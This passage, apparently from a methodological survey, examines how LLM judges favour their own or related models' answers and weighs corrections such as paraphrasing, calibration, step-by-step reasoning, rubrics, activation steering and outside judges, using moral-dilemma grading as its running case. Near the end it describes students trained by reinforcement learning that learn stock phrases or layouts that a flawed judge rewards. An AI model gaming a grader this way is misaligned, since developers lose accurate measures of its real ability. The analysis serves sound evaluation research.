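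Shared belief explains why self-preference survived the paraphrase, but not so easily why it increased. In the four-term model of a score, the judge's margin in favor of its own answer is

$$(q_{\text{own}} - q_{\text{rival}}) + (f_{\text{own}} - f_{\text{rival}}) + (e_{\text{own}} - e_{\text{rival}})$$

plus noise. Paraphrasing the rival's answer should raise $f_{\text{rival}}$, the credit it gets for familiar style, and leave the other terms alone. The margin should then shrink. Since it grew, at least one other thing must have changed.

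The paraphrase may have made the rival's answer worse. The judge was restating an argument for a conclusion it had rejected, and it could have dropped a convincing detail from the passage. Applying the synonym experiment's third-party control to the paraphrases would test this, but Mahbub and Feng don't report doing so. The effects of style and agreement also may not simply add together. A judge might give agreement more weight when two answers look alike, which is closer to what Mahbub and Feng propose. Their experiment shows that self-preference remains when the answers share a style, but not how much of the increase came from shared belief.

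A developer could easily make the same mistake with a student by having the generator rewrite the student's answers in a uniform style before grading them. A generator that overvalues loyalty might change "report the error, even though your colleague will resent it" to "consider your colleague, and report the error if necessary", and it would then grade its own version of the student's advice.

### One model's choice with another's reasons

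To test whether style or belief had more influence on the judge, Mahbub and Feng paired the judge's wrong option with a reason written by the rival, and the rival's correct option with a reason written by the judge. The judge would stay with its original option if its preference depended mostly on agreement, and switch to the correct one if it depended mostly on its own style.

The three stronger judges chose the correct option more often when it came with their own writing. The two weaker judges instead chose their original wrong option more often when the rival had argued for it. Mahbub and Feng read this as evidence that stronger models favor their own text even when it supports an option they didn't originally choose, and that shared belief matters more to weaker models.

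A simpler explanation is that the judges followed the better argument and didn't favor their own style. A strong model probably writes a better argument than its rival, even for an option it didn't choose, so in this experiment its argument would help the rival's correct option. A weak judge's rival is usually stronger, and the rival's better argument now supports the weak judge's wrong option. Following the better argument would therefore produce both results. Having an outside judge grade the same crossed answers would test this. If it also switched, the arguments would explain the change.

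The same design would work for moral questions if applied with care. The generator could write the case for reporting the nurse's colleague, and the student could write the case for a private conversation. If the generator still chose the private conversation, shared belief would be a likely reason. But arguments for opposite verdicts usually involve different considerations, so swapping the verdicts would change much more than style.

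### A recheck against other models' wrong answers

Roytburg and colleagues applied their evaluator-quality baseline to the reading questions from Mahbub and Feng's experiment, using three of the five judges. The baseline replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. The table shows the average probability that a judge voted for its own wrong answer, and how much higher this was than its probability of voting for another model's wrong answer.

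| Judge | Own wrong answer | Excess over another model's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.0% | −6.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.5% | −7.6 points |
| Llama-4-Scout | 35.3% | +6.5 points |

Only Llama-4-Scout favored its own wrong answers, by 6 to 8 points against each of the four rivals. The two smaller judges gave other models' wrong answers more support than their own, so they had no harmful self-preference to remove. When replacing two words made one of these judges more accurate, the replacement increased the judge's existing tendency to underrate its own answers. This happened to help Llama-3.1-8B, whose overall accuracy rose the most of the nine.

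The recheck uses answers from DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-4-Maverick as rivals but doesn't test either model as a judge. The original experiment found some of the strongest self-preference in these two judges, and the baseline has generally left more bias in stronger models. Roytburg and colleagues also give no separate results for the rewritten answers. Their finding therefore changes the estimate of self-preference in the weaker judges before rewriting, but doesn't show how well rewriting works in the judges where it is most needed.

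### Removing style, format or wording from students' answers

Unlike the models in the reading experiment, the students in Li and colleagues' rewriting experiment had learned from a judge's text. Li and colleagues gave the students' answers to Qwen-3-8B, which was neither a generator nor a judge, and asked it to remove one feature at a time while keeping the meaning: style (such as tone and sentence rhythm), format, or wording. The judges then compared the rewritten answers. Gemini 2.0 replaced Gemini 1.5, which was no longer available.

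| Answers the judges compared | GPT and Gemini | Llama and Gemini | GPT and Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 18.8% | 2.3% |
| Style removed | 9.0% | 14.6% | 3.3% |
| Format removed | 9.8% | 14.5% | 1.9% |
| Wording changed | 11.2% | 18.2% | 2.4% |

The preference leakage score rises when each judge favors its own student. For GPT and Gemini, removing style cut the score by about half, removing format cut it by 44%, and changing the wording cut it by 36%. For Llama and Gemini, the same changes cut it by only 22%, 23% and 3%. GPT and Llama had almost no leakage to remove. Li and colleagues describe wording as a minor factor, which is true for Llama and Gemini but hard to reconcile with the 36% fall for GPT and Gemini.

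The three falls for GPT and Gemini are 8.5, 7.7 and 6.3 points. They add up to 22.5 points, more than the original score, so the rewrites must overlap in what they remove. The rewrite that was meant to change only the format probably changed some sentences as well. Any rewrite by Qwen also replaces part of the original style with Qwen's. Comparing these results with those from a rewrite that had no instruction to remove anything would show how much of the fall came from rewriting in general.

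Because each rewrite targeted one feature, the experiment can't show how much leakage would remain after removing all three. The leakage that remained after each rewrite might come from the other two features, traces that the 8-billion-parameter rewriter failed to remove, or views that the student learned from its generator. Still, this is the most direct evidence that features of a student's writing can inflate its score, and that changing the writing can remove some of that inflation.

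### Why the results differ

The studies reached different conclusions about whether rewriting reduces bias, partly because they used different methods. The table also includes the rewriting experiment by Chen, Wang and colleagues.

| Study | Who rewrote | What they rewrote | What happened to the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahbub and Feng, synonyms | Llama-3.3-70B | Two words of the judge's own answer | Fell |
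| Mahbub and Feng, programs | Qwen3-Coder-480B | The judge's own program | Fell or stayed the same |
| Mahbub and Feng, paraphrase | The judge | The rival's whole answer | Rose |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen-3-8B | The students' answers | Fell for two pairs, by varying amounts |
| Chen, Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 | Both answers | Fell by more than half for one judge |

The bias rose only when the judge rewrote the answers. A judge's paraphrase reflects its style and its interpretation of the question, and either could affect the grade. Using a separate model to paraphrase avoids the most obvious conflict, though that model may be related to the judge in other ways.

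The result also depends on whose answer is changed. Altering only the judge's answer makes it less familiar and leaves the rival alone, so if familiarity matters, the judge's preference for its own answer can only weaken. Rewriting both answers treats them more evenly but can leave some of the original difference. Mahbub and Feng's two main experiments also differed in scale. One changed two words and the other rewrote an entire answer, so the second was much more likely to change the meaning.

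Each measure can also make rewriting look more effective than it is. Accuracy on cases where the judge's own answer is wrong improves whenever the judge favors its own answer less, whether or not that change is justified. A leakage score shrinks whenever the two judges' verdicts become more alike. If a rewriter made two students' answers nearly identical, both judges would choose almost at random, and each student would win about half the time with each judge. The score would approach zero, but the developer could no longer tell the students apart. A measure based on human preferences is less prone to this problem, and paraphrasing didn't reduce bias when Li and colleagues later tested it against human labels.

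The effect of rewriting probably also depends on how closely the judge is related to the text. Substituting synonyms had less effect when judges evaluated other models' answers than when they evaluated their own. A student's text falls somewhere between these cases, because the student is a different model but learned from the judge. In a before-and-after test, the judge wrote neither answer. Replacing two words may therefore have little effect, while removing the headings, openings and sentence patterns that the student learned from its generator could have more.

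### What a paraphraser can change

A paraphraser writes in its own style, so if it comes from the same family as the judge, its version may be more familiar to the judge than the original. This does little harm in a pairwise comparison if both answers become more familiar by about the same amount, but it can raise every score in single-answer grading. A developer who compares rewritten post-training answers with untouched pre-training answers would therefore measure the paraphraser's effect on scores as well as the change in the student. Both sets need the same paraphrasing, done by a model unrelated to the judge, the generator or the student.

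Changes of content are more serious on moral questions, because small choices of wording can carry the judgment. "You must report the error" is different advice from "you may want to report the error". Changing "careless" to "unlucky" in a description of a colleague's mistake removes the blame. The order of the paragraphs can indicate which consideration matters most. A paraphraser told only to keep the meaning has to decide which of these features are part of it, and its own moral views affect that decision.

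A capable paraphraser may also fix flaws in an answer. Suppose the trained student's advice mentions that the patient is due another dose that night, and the untrained model's advice does not. The paraphraser hides a real improvement if it adds this fact to the untrained model's answer or drops it while shortening the student's. Removing style can also make an answer worse, because clear organization helps a worried nurse follow advice and a considerate tone may be part of what makes the advice good. If the student learned these qualities from its generator, a plain rewrite would hide that improvement.

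Mahbub and Feng worked with programs, so they could rerun the tests after each rewrite. The nearest equivalent for moral advice is to have people compare the two versions without knowing which is the original. For each version, they could write down the recommendation, the facts it depends on, the considerations mentioned, the weight given to each and any conditions attached. If any of these differ, the paraphrase has changed the content. Checking both versions against a detailed rubric takes less work, since they should meet the same criteria, but it would miss changes of emphasis that no criterion covers.

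The third-party comparison also helps here. If outside judges or people prefer one version of the same answer, the paraphrase has changed something other than its resemblance to the generator. But asking them only which version is better isn't enough, because two versions could be equally good overall while one gives more weight to loyalty and the other to safety.

A developer also needs to know whether the paraphrase removed the original style. Training a classifier like Li and colleagues' on the rewritten answers would show how much trace of each generator remains. Accuracy near chance would suggest that little remains. Accuracy well above chance would be harder to interpret, because students of different generators may differ in the advice they give as well as in style. The developer could also check the judge's perplexity on the rewritten answers, where available.

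### What remains after rewriting

Even a perfect rewrite would remove only part of the inflation. Return to the opening example, in which the generator picks the post-training answer four times out of five. Odds of 4 to 1 have a natural logarithm of about 1.39. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 0.60 of this comes from familiar style, 0.50 from moral mistakes the student shares with the generator, and 0.29 from real improvement. Using $\sigma$ for the logistic function, the win rates are:

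- original answers: $\sigma(0.60 + 0.50 + 0.29) \approx 80\%$
- style removed: $\sigma(0.50 + 0.29) \approx 69\%$
- real improvement only: $\sigma(0.29) \approx 57\%$

The fall from 80% to 69% shows that style mattered. The 69% still overstates the student's true win rate, because nearly two thirds of the remaining log odds come from mistakes the student shares with the grader. The developer sees only the 80% and 69% figures and can't calculate the true win rate from them. Even if the rewritten answers still won 80% of the time, the grade could be biased, since shared beliefs alone could keep the rate high.

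Mahbub and Feng conclude that researchers can't remove self-preference completely, because a judge would have to decide without regard to what it believes is correct. They suggest trying instead to keep the judge from relying too heavily on its prior belief. On a reading question, the judge can check that belief against the passage. But when two pieces of advice to the nurse differ only in how much weight they give loyalty relative to the patient's safety, the judge grades by its own moral view, which rewriting the answers doesn't change.

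## Trials of other corrections

Instead of rewriting the answers, a developer can correct the grading, for example by adding a warning to the judge's prompt or adjusting its scores afterwards. Li and colleagues compared several such corrections when they tried to correct GPT-4's bias, using pairs of answers for which people had already chosen a winner. The pairs came from three public collections and included answers from models trained on GPT text, such as Vicuna and Alpaca.

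Their measure, error bias, compares a judge's mistakes in two directions:

$$\text{error bias} = \frac{N(\text{judge picks target, people pick other})}{N(\text{people pick other})} - \frac{N(\text{judge picks other, people pick target})}{N(\text{people pick target})}$$

The target is the answer that the judge may be favoring. If the judge wrongly picks the target in 30 of 100 pairs where people preferred the other answer, and wrongly rejects it in 12 of 100 pairs where people preferred it, the error bias is 30 − 12 = 18 points. This is close to what Li and colleagues measured without any correction.

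| Correction | Error bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Warning against self-preference in the prompt | 18.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| Calibration with one adjustment for all pairs | 20.7 |
| Calibration with a separate adjustment for each context | 7.3 |

The warning told the judge to stay impartial and to consider only content and relevance. It didn't help, perhaps because a judge that can't identify its student's answers can't determine when to apply it. The warning also doesn't address familiar style or moral errors that the judge and student share. Only the last row shows a large improvement. Li and colleagues call these results preliminary and give no sample size or margin of error, so differences of a point or two may be chance.

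It is unclear which bias fell in that row. The main text describes pairs in which a student of GPT-4 wrote one answer, and an appendix adds that GPT-4 wrote the other. If GPT-4's answer was the target, error bias measures how far GPT-4 favors itself over its student. That bias would make the student look worse than GPT-4, whereas preference leakage makes a student look better than it is.

An error bias of zero is also not always the right goal. A judge that chooses at random has an error bias of zero. Mistakes in the human labels can also make a perfect judge look biased, as they do with the harmful rate. If the target is better in 80 of 100 pairs and the labels are right 80% of the time, a perfect judge has an error bias of 44 points. A correction that brought this to zero would make the judge worse.

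### How calibration works

Calibration estimates a judge's bias on one set of pairs and subtracts it from the judge's verdicts on another. Li and colleagues describe their two methods in words. A simple version starts with the judge's log odds for the target:

$$\ell(x) = \log\frac{P_J(\text{target} \mid x)}{P_J(\text{other} \mid x)}, \qquad \ell'(x) = \ell(x) - b$$

The judge picks the target when $\ell'$ is positive. Auto-calibration uses a single $b$ for all pairs, estimated from the probabilities the judge gave each choice on the held-out set. Contextual calibration uses a different $b$ for each kind of case, estimated from similar held-out pairs.

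Auto-calibration raised the error bias from 17.8 to 20.7. Subtracting a positive $b$ can change verdicts only from the target to the other answer, so it can't raise the error bias. The estimated $b$ must therefore have been negative, unless something else changed between the two runs. This could happen if the target answers in the held-out set were mostly worse. The judge would usually reject them, and an estimate based only on its choices would count the difference in quality as bias against them.

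Trusted labels prevent this mistake. In the opening example, the generator prefers the post-training answer four times out of five (log odds of 1.39). Suppose people prefer it four times out of seven on the same held-out dilemmas (log odds of 0.29). If all pairs are alike, the bias is the difference, 1.10, and subtracting it leaves the real improvement. Without the human figure, the developer can't divide 1.39 into bias and improvement. Subtracting all of it would bring the log odds to zero and erase the improvement along with the bias. Li and colleagues drew their pairs from human-labeled collections but don't say whether they used the human verdicts to estimate $b$.

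Calibration against human verdicts is the only correction in the comparison that can address both familiar style and shared moral error, because $b$ covers the whole gap between the judge and people, although it removes that gap only on average. If the generator overrates advice to speak privately to the nurse's colleague and correctly grades advice to report the error, a single adjustment penalizes both equally. Separate adjustments for dilemmas about loyalty would do better, but each requires its own labels. Calibration also leaves in place any moral error that the labelers share with the generator.

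A developer would need to calibrate on before-and-after answers from its own student, since a judge's bias toward Vicuna may differ from its bias toward a new student. Some companies also don't release the probabilities that this version of the method uses. When the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, the limit that Dorner and colleagues proved still applies, so no such correction can reduce the number of trusted verdicts needed by more than half.

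### Reasoning before the verdict

A judge that writes out its reasoning may find a mistake that it would miss if it answered at once. Chen and colleagues, who measured how often judges chose their own wrong answer over a correct one, tested this with five models in three settings. In the first, the judge returned only a letter. In the second, the same model reasoned step by step, writing about 100 to 240 tokens per verdict in mathematics. In the third, they replaced each judge with a related model that had learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and wrote about 800 to 1,500 tokens per verdict in mathematics.

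Roytburg and colleagues repeated the first two settings with the same five judges and added their control. They measured how much more often a judge voted for its own wrong answer than for another model's wrong answer. The table averages the published results over the five judges, with harmful rates in percent and excess in percentage points.

| Task | Harmful rate: no reasoning | Step by step | Long reasoning | Excess for own answer: no reasoning | Step by step |
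|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50.2 | 29.3 | 21.7 | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| Knowledge | 65.9 | 54.1 | 48.8 | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Programming | 52.2 | 32.0 | 11.1 | 4.8 | 2.1 |

The harmful rate fell for every judge on every task when the judge reasoned step by step, and fell further with the long-reasoning models. Part of that further drop may come from the change of model. The long-reasoning judges also graded their own answers, so they erred on different questions. A tie verdict also counted as an improvement, even though the judge hadn't recognized the better answer.

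The gains were smallest on knowledge questions, and Chen and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps most on tasks that require it. Reasoning lets a judge redo a calculation or trace a program but doesn't supply facts the judge never learned.

In mathematics, however, the excess rose for three of the five judges. Qwen2.5-14B went from giving its own wrong answers 2.8 points less support than another model's to giving them 18.4 points more. A judge that works through the problem again may repeat its original mistake, which would make its own solution look right and another model's wrong solution look wrong. Roytburg and colleagues didn't test that explanation. The two runs cover different numbers of examples (29 and 148 for Qwen2.5-7B in mathematics), so the comparison is rough.

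Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the benefits of reasoning are inconsistent, and say that self-preference rose on knowledge questions. Their figures support this only before the control is applied. When the judges reasoned, four of the five gave their own wrong answers more support, but support for other models' wrong answers rose by more for all five, so the excess support for their own answers fell. Reasoning seems to have made these judges less partial to themselves but no better at rejecting wrong answers, which conflicts with the lower harmful rates that Chen and colleagues found. Differences in the examples and in the treatment of ties may partly explain the conflict.

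The evidence for step-by-step reasoning is weaker on general requests, which are closer to moral advice. In Li and colleagues' comparison, it lowered the error bias by only 2.2 points. Yang and colleagues had judges compare their own answers with answers of equal quality. When they tried step-by-step reasoning on four strongly biased judges, it sometimes raised the bias slightly. Training a model to reason doesn't guarantee neutrality either. On Yang and colleagues' measure, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B had a bias of +0.124, compared with +0.090 for the ordinary version.

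Reasoning mainly helps with errors of substance, and only those that further thought can expose. It may lead the generator to account for the patient's next dose, but it is unlikely to change how much weight the generator gives loyalty. Reasoning has no direct effect on a judge's preference for familiar style, although a judge that spends longer on the content may rely less on style.

### Separate criteria

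When a judge gives only an overall verdict, one attractive feature, such as a familiar layout, can influence the whole grade. Yang and colleagues tried to prevent this by having the judge choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won at least three of the five criteria won the comparison. As before, the judge saw each pair in both orders.

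Using separate criteria reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average across the four judges tested, and the judges remained about as good at picking the better answer when the difference was large. Most of the improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, from 0.307 to about 0.09. The other three judges, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Gemma models, must therefore have improved by only 10% to 19% on average, depending on whether the 31.5% is the fall in the average bias or the average of the four individual falls. All four judges initially favored their own answers, so it is unknown whether separate criteria would also help judges that underrate theirs, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

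The paper describes the baseline in two different ways, so the comparison may have changed more than the number of criteria. In one part, the judge chooses between two answers, while in another it scores each answer alone from 0 to 10 on the same five qualities. If the second description is correct, switching from scoring to direct comparison could account for some of the improvement.

A majority vote doesn't reduce bias by itself. If a judge leaned toward its own answer 60% of the time on each of five criteria, independently, it would win the majority vote 68% of the time. Splitting the verdict therefore helps only if it weakens the lean on individual criteria, or makes the judge less consistent. The second possibility matters because the measure counts only choices that survive a change of order. Suppose a judge is consistent on a share $C$ of pairs, whoever wrote the answers, and picks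 its own answer in a share $s$ of its consistent verdicts. Its bias is then

$$\beta = C\left(s - \tfrac12\right)$$

If the new format lowered $C$ by a third, $\beta$ would also fall by a third, even if the judge favored itself just as strongly in its consistent verdicts. High accuracy on pairs with a large difference in quality doesn't rule this out, because the bias measure uses pairs of nearly equal quality.

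Grading on separate criteria mainly reduces bias toward familiar style, because a recognizable layout is less likely to affect a verdict on accuracy than an overall verdict. It does little about moral errors that the grader and student share. A generator that overvalues loyalty may rate advice to stay silent as more relevant, more accurate and more logical, which is enough for that advice to win the vote.

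### Rubrics

A rubric written by people goes further because people decide what a good answer should contain, and the judge only checks whether a given answer contains it. Pombal and colleagues (2026) studied rubrics made of yes-or-no criteria and, according to Ansari and colleagues, found that self-preference persisted even when the criteria were fully objective.

In their medical study, Ansari and colleagues had the judges rank the answers to 100 randomly chosen questions again, without first scoring them on the five criteria. The judges showed self-preference both with and without the criteria. This experiment shows that scoring answers on a list of criteria first doesn't make the overall ranking impartial. It is a weaker test of rubric grading itself, because the judges could rank the answers in an order that contradicted their scores.

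Small errors on individual criteria can add up to a misleading improvement in the total score. Suppose a rubric has 25 equally weighted criteria, and the student's answers meet 15 of them both before and after training. If the judge wrongly credits the earlier answers with one extra criterion and the later answers with three, the score rises from 64% to 72%, even though the student meets no more criteria than before.

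A rubric can help correct a moral error that the judge and generator share, provided the people who write the rubric don't make the same error. How much it helps depends on how specific the criteria are. "Mentions that the patient is due another dose" leaves the judge little to decide, while "Gives appropriate weight to loyalty" leaves the judge to decide how much weight loyalty deserves. Leaving style out of the criteria can also reduce its effect, though a judge may still be more likely to decide that a familiar answer meets a vague criterion.

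### Steering the judge's activations

Activation steering alters a model's activations while it reads, without retraining it. In *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), Roytburg, Nguyen and colleagues used it against self-preference. One common way to build a steering vector is to run the model on examples that show the unwanted behavior and on examples that don't, then take the difference between the average activations:

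$$v = \bar h_{\text{biased}} - \bar h_{\text{unbiased}}, \qquad h' = h - \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the model's activation at some layer while it judges a new pair, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. If the bias corresponds to a single direction in the activations, subtracting that direction should reduce the bias without changing other judgments. The team also tried vectors found by optimization.

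Steering reduced unjustified self-preference by up to 97%, much more than prompting or further training with direct preference optimization. But it was unreliable when the judge had been right to prefer its own answer and when its verdict had already been unbiased. The team took this as a sign that self-preference involves several directions, or a pattern that no single direction can capture. The 97% reduction alone is weak evidence that the judge became more accurate, because a judge that always voted against itself would also have no unjustified self-preference.

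Roytburg and colleagues later found that many apparent cases of self-preference disappear when the comparison includes another model's wrong answer. A vector built from uncontrolled examples might therefore capture the judge's uncertainty about hard questions. They advise researchers to use controlled measurements to choose the examples for such vectors.

Steering could act on familiar style or on shared moral error, depending on how the two sets of examples differ, and a developer can't tell which from the vector. To target moral error, the developer would need examples in which the generator's moral verdict was known to be wrong, which again requires trusted labels. The developer also needs access to the model's activations, which companies don't normally provide for closed models.

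### Judges from outside the family

The simplest correction is to use a judge that didn't write the student's training data, because the student hasn't learned to imitate that judge's style. The judge should also come from outside the generator's model family, since sibling models showed some leakage in experiments by Li and colleagues. It should not have learned from the generator's text or verdicts either. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from several families.

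If the generator is one of four judges and overrates its student by 20 points while the other three are unbiased, the average score is 5 points too high, and removing the generator corrects it. But if all four judges also overvalue loyalty, and this adds 10 points to the student's score, removing the generator still leaves the average 10 points too high. Excluding related judges reduces bias toward the style that the student learned from its generator, but it reduces moral error only where the outside judges don't make the same mistake.

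## How moral reasoning has been graded in practice

To grade a student's moral reasoning, someone has to write the training answers, set the standard and apply it. The grade can become circular if the same model or closely related models do more than one of these jobs. Four published projects divided the work differently. *MoReBench* scored existing models against criteria that experts wrote. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, trained two models to do well on those criteria. Zhu and Lazar had models write their own criteria, and Chakraborty and colleagues trained a small model on larger models' moral reasoning.

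| Project | Source of the training answers | Source of the standard | Judge | Could the judge favor its kin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MoReBench* | No training | Human experts | GPT-oss-120b | Yes, it also scored itself and related models |
| Zhang and colleagues | The students' own attempts | The same experts | Probably the small Qwen model that gave the rewards | Yes, one student was a Qwen model |
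| Zhu and Lazar | No training | Experts and the tested models | GPT-oss-120b and GPT-5.4 | Yes, GPT-5.4 compared its own criteria with human ones |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral Large | Labels in existing datasets | None | No, but GPT-4 wrote one set of labels |

### What human criteria take away from the judge

In one *MoReBench* dilemma, a mountaineering party is doing medical research when its strongest climber shows early signs of altitude sickness, and the leader has minutes to decide whether to turn back. Under the experts' rubric, an answer earns 3 points for considering that the climber's illness could signal danger for the others, and loses 3 for recommending that the party leave the climber behind with a colleague.

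Humans set the criteria and their weights, so a judge that overvalues research can't change them. This removes the circularity from deciding what matters and how much, where a generator's mistaken standard would do the most harm.

Vague criteria and the experts' moral blind spots remain a problem, as with any rubric. More than half of the 53 experts came from the United States. A second expert reviewed each list, but this doesn't catch mistakes that both experts share.

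Some criteria also reward features that a student could learn as a template. The climbing list gives points for summarizing the dilemma, stating a clear conclusion and explaining how the conclusion follows from the reasoning. These features would suit an answer to almost any dilemma, and a student can learn to include them from its generator's answers without getting better at weighing a climber's life against a research grant.

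### Checking the judge against experts

To choose a judge, the *MoReBench* team collected responses to 100 dilemmas from GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1. Two experts independently marked whether each response met each criterion, and the team picked one expert's marks at random as the reference. It then measured each candidate judge's agreement with the reference by macro-F1:

$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac12\left(\frac{2a}{2a+b+c} + \frac{2d}{2d+b+c}\right)$$

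Here $a$ is the number of criteria that both the judge and the expert mark as met, $b$ is the number that only the judge marks as met, $c$ is the number that only the expert marks as met, and $d$ is the number that both mark as unmet. The measure gives equal weight to agreement on "yes" and agreement on "no", so a judge can't do well by always giving the more common answer.

An overall score could hide a judge's poor grading of one model's answers. A judge that scored 85% on two models' answers and 60% on a third's would average 77%, about the same as a judge that scored 77% on all three. The team therefore calculated macro-F1 separately for each of the three answer sources, for dilemmas in which an AI advises a person, and for dilemmas in which it must act itself. It ranked judges by the lowest of these five scores.

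GPT-5 came first, and its lowest score, 77.46%, was on its own answers. GPT-oss-120b's lowest score was 76.29%, on dilemmas in which the AI must act, and the team used this much cheaper model for the benchmark. Both judges' scores varied little with the source of the answers. GPT-oss-120b scored 77.0% on Claude's answers, 77.4% on DeepSeek's and 77.1% on those from GPT-5, which is also an OpenAI model.

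That consistency is reassuring about accuracy but is little evidence about favoritism, because macro-F1 doesn't show whether a judge's errors raise or lower scores. Swapping $b$ and $c$ in the formula leaves the result unchanged. Suppose that out of 100 criteria, a judge and an expert agree that 38 are met and 38 are not. If the judge wrongly credits 20 of the remaining 24 and wrongly rejects 4, it counts 58 criteria as met while the expert counts 42. With the errors reversed, the judge counts 42 and the expert 58. Macro-F1 is 76% both times. A judge could therefore overstate its relative's score by 16 points, understate a rival's by 16 and still look equally accurate on both. Publishing $b$ and $c$ for each answer source would show whether this happens.

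The validation also included no answers from GPT-oss-120b, even though it is one of the models the benchmark scores. It ranked itself eleventh of 14 when judging the models' thinking traces, the reasoning they write before a final answer. A low rank doesn't rule out self-preference, as the medical study showed.

It is also unclear how the judges compare with a second human expert. The expert comparison gives a macro-F1 of 74.9%, which would mean both judges predict the reference marks better than the second expert does. But the team also reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 between the two experts (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). When two markers say yes about equally often, macro-F1 equals $(1+\kappa)/2$, so a kappa of 0.75 should correspond to a macro-F1 of about 87%. If the kappa is right, both judges do much worse than the second expert.

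### Coverage and length

A longer response has more chances to meet a criterion. *MoReBench* therefore reports a second score, which multiplies the first by 1,000 and divides it by the average response length in characters. This correction greatly changes the ranking of the models. The score for GPT-5's thinking traces falls from 61.3 to 15.7, while the score for Claude Opus 4.1's much shorter traces falls only from 50.9 to 40.0.

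A student could improve on one score and get worse on the other. If fine-tuning on page-long answers raised its ordinary score from 50 to 60 but doubled its average answer length from 1,500 to 3,000 characters, its corrected score would fall from 33 to 20. Neither result is clearly right, because the ordinary score rewards padding and the corrected one penalizes useful detail as much as padding. A developer could avoid the problem by asking the student for answers of the same length before and after fine-tuning.

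For the 30 dilemmas on which experts argued opposite conclusions, they also wrote deliberately weak and middling arguments. All the arguments were about 500 words long, and the scores separated the three levels, so the criteria capture something about quality. But the strong arguments scored 53 and 55 out of 100, no better than the average model's thinking trace, and traces from a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters averaged 70. Unless that model reasons much better than trained philosophers, a high score depends heavily on how many of the listed points a text mentions. A good essay may leave out many of those points to develop the few that decide the case.

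### Students trained on a judge's scores

Zhang and colleagues tested whether moral reasoning calls for training methods that preserve a variety of answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning, with a judge's scores as the reward. This takes so many gradings that using GPT-5 as the judge would have been too expensive. Instead, they had GPT-5 grade a set of answers from various models against the experts' criteria, then fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to reproduce its gradings.

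The small judge's decisions produced a reward for each answer:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i\, j_i}{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i} - \frac{\sum_{w_i<0} |w_i|\, j_i}{\sum_{w_i<0} |w_i|}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight the experts gave criterion $i$, and $j_i$ is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise. The first fraction is the share of available credit the answer earns, and the second is the share of possible penalties it incurs.

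Dividing the penalties by their own total makes the reward very sensitive to decisions on the few criteria that carry them. An average list has 23 criteria, and about two carry penalties. If those two have equal weights, a wrong decision on one of them moves the reward by 0.5, while a wrong decision on one of the other 21 typically moves it by about 0.05. *MoReBench* puts all the weights in one total, so its scores aren't comparable with these rewards.

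The table shows results for DAPO, the most successful of the five training methods. "Public" dilemmas are the ordinary ones, and "Theory" dilemmas require reasoning within a given moral theory, such as utilitarianism.

| Student | Dilemmas | Before | After | Small judge's agreement with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Public | 0.37 | 0.67 | 87.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Public | 0.44 | 0.69 | 87.1% |
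| Qwen2.5-7B | Theory | 0.45 | 0.76 | 69.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Theory | 0.49 | 0.74 | 69.2% |

Zhang and colleagues don't explicitly say which judge produced these scores. Their introduction says the small Qwen model judges responses under the benchmark's protocol, so the scores probably came from the same judge as the rewards. They also say GPT-5 was the original benchmark's judge, but *MoReBench* used GPT-oss-120b for its published scores.

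If the small judge did produce the final scores, the rise from 0.37 to 0.67 shows only that the student learned to write answers that this judge scores highly. It is unknown how much the scores would rise under another judge. The paper also doesn't describe a separate set of dilemmas for testing the students, so part of the gain may not carry over to new cases. Final scores from GPT-5 would be somewhat stronger evidence, but the small judge learned from GPT-5's gradings and would have passed some of GPT-5's mistakes on to the student.

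There could be many of those mistakes. For a rough estimate, suppose GPT-5 matches an expert on 78% of yes-or-no decisions, the small judge matches GPT-5 on 87%, and their errors are independent. The small judge then matches the expert when it agrees with GPT-5 and GPT-5 agrees with the expert, or when both pairs disagree. This happens $0.87 \times 0.78 + 0.13 \times 0.22 \approx 71\%$ of the time. With the lower agreement on Theory dilemmas, the figure is about 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

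A judge's random errors would mostly average out in an ordinary test, but reinforcement learning can amplify them. If the judge wrongly credits a stock phrase about "all affected stakeholders", attempts with the phrase score higher, and training makes the phrase more common. The 87% agreement was measured on answers that had not been optimized against the judge, so agreement on the trained students' answers could be lower. Scores rose just as much on Theory dilemmas, where the judge was far less reliable, which is a warning sign. The simplest check would be to have GPT-5, an outside judge and a few experts regrade a sample of the final answers.

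The Qwen judge showed no clear sign of favoring the Qwen student. That student gained about 0.05 more than the Llama student, but it started lower and had no earlier instruction training, so it had more to learn.

The trained students' answers were also very similar. In one dilemma, a fashion blogger must decide whether to praise a poor dress to keep a brand's favor. Zhang and colleagues compared six answers from students trained with three methods. All six analyzed the situation, listed the pros and cons of two options, and recommended an honest but constructive review along with a private message to the brand. In the examples the researchers plotted, high-scoring moral answers clustered more tightly than high-scoring solutions to mathematics problems.

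They conclude that good moral answers resemble one another more than good mathematical ones do. But the answers would also cluster if a small judge rewarded one layout, or if the criteria asked every answer to cover both options and reach a conclusion. The advice to the blogger is sensible, but the similarity of the answers can't show whether the students learned to find sensible advice or learned a form that scores well.

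### When models write the criteria

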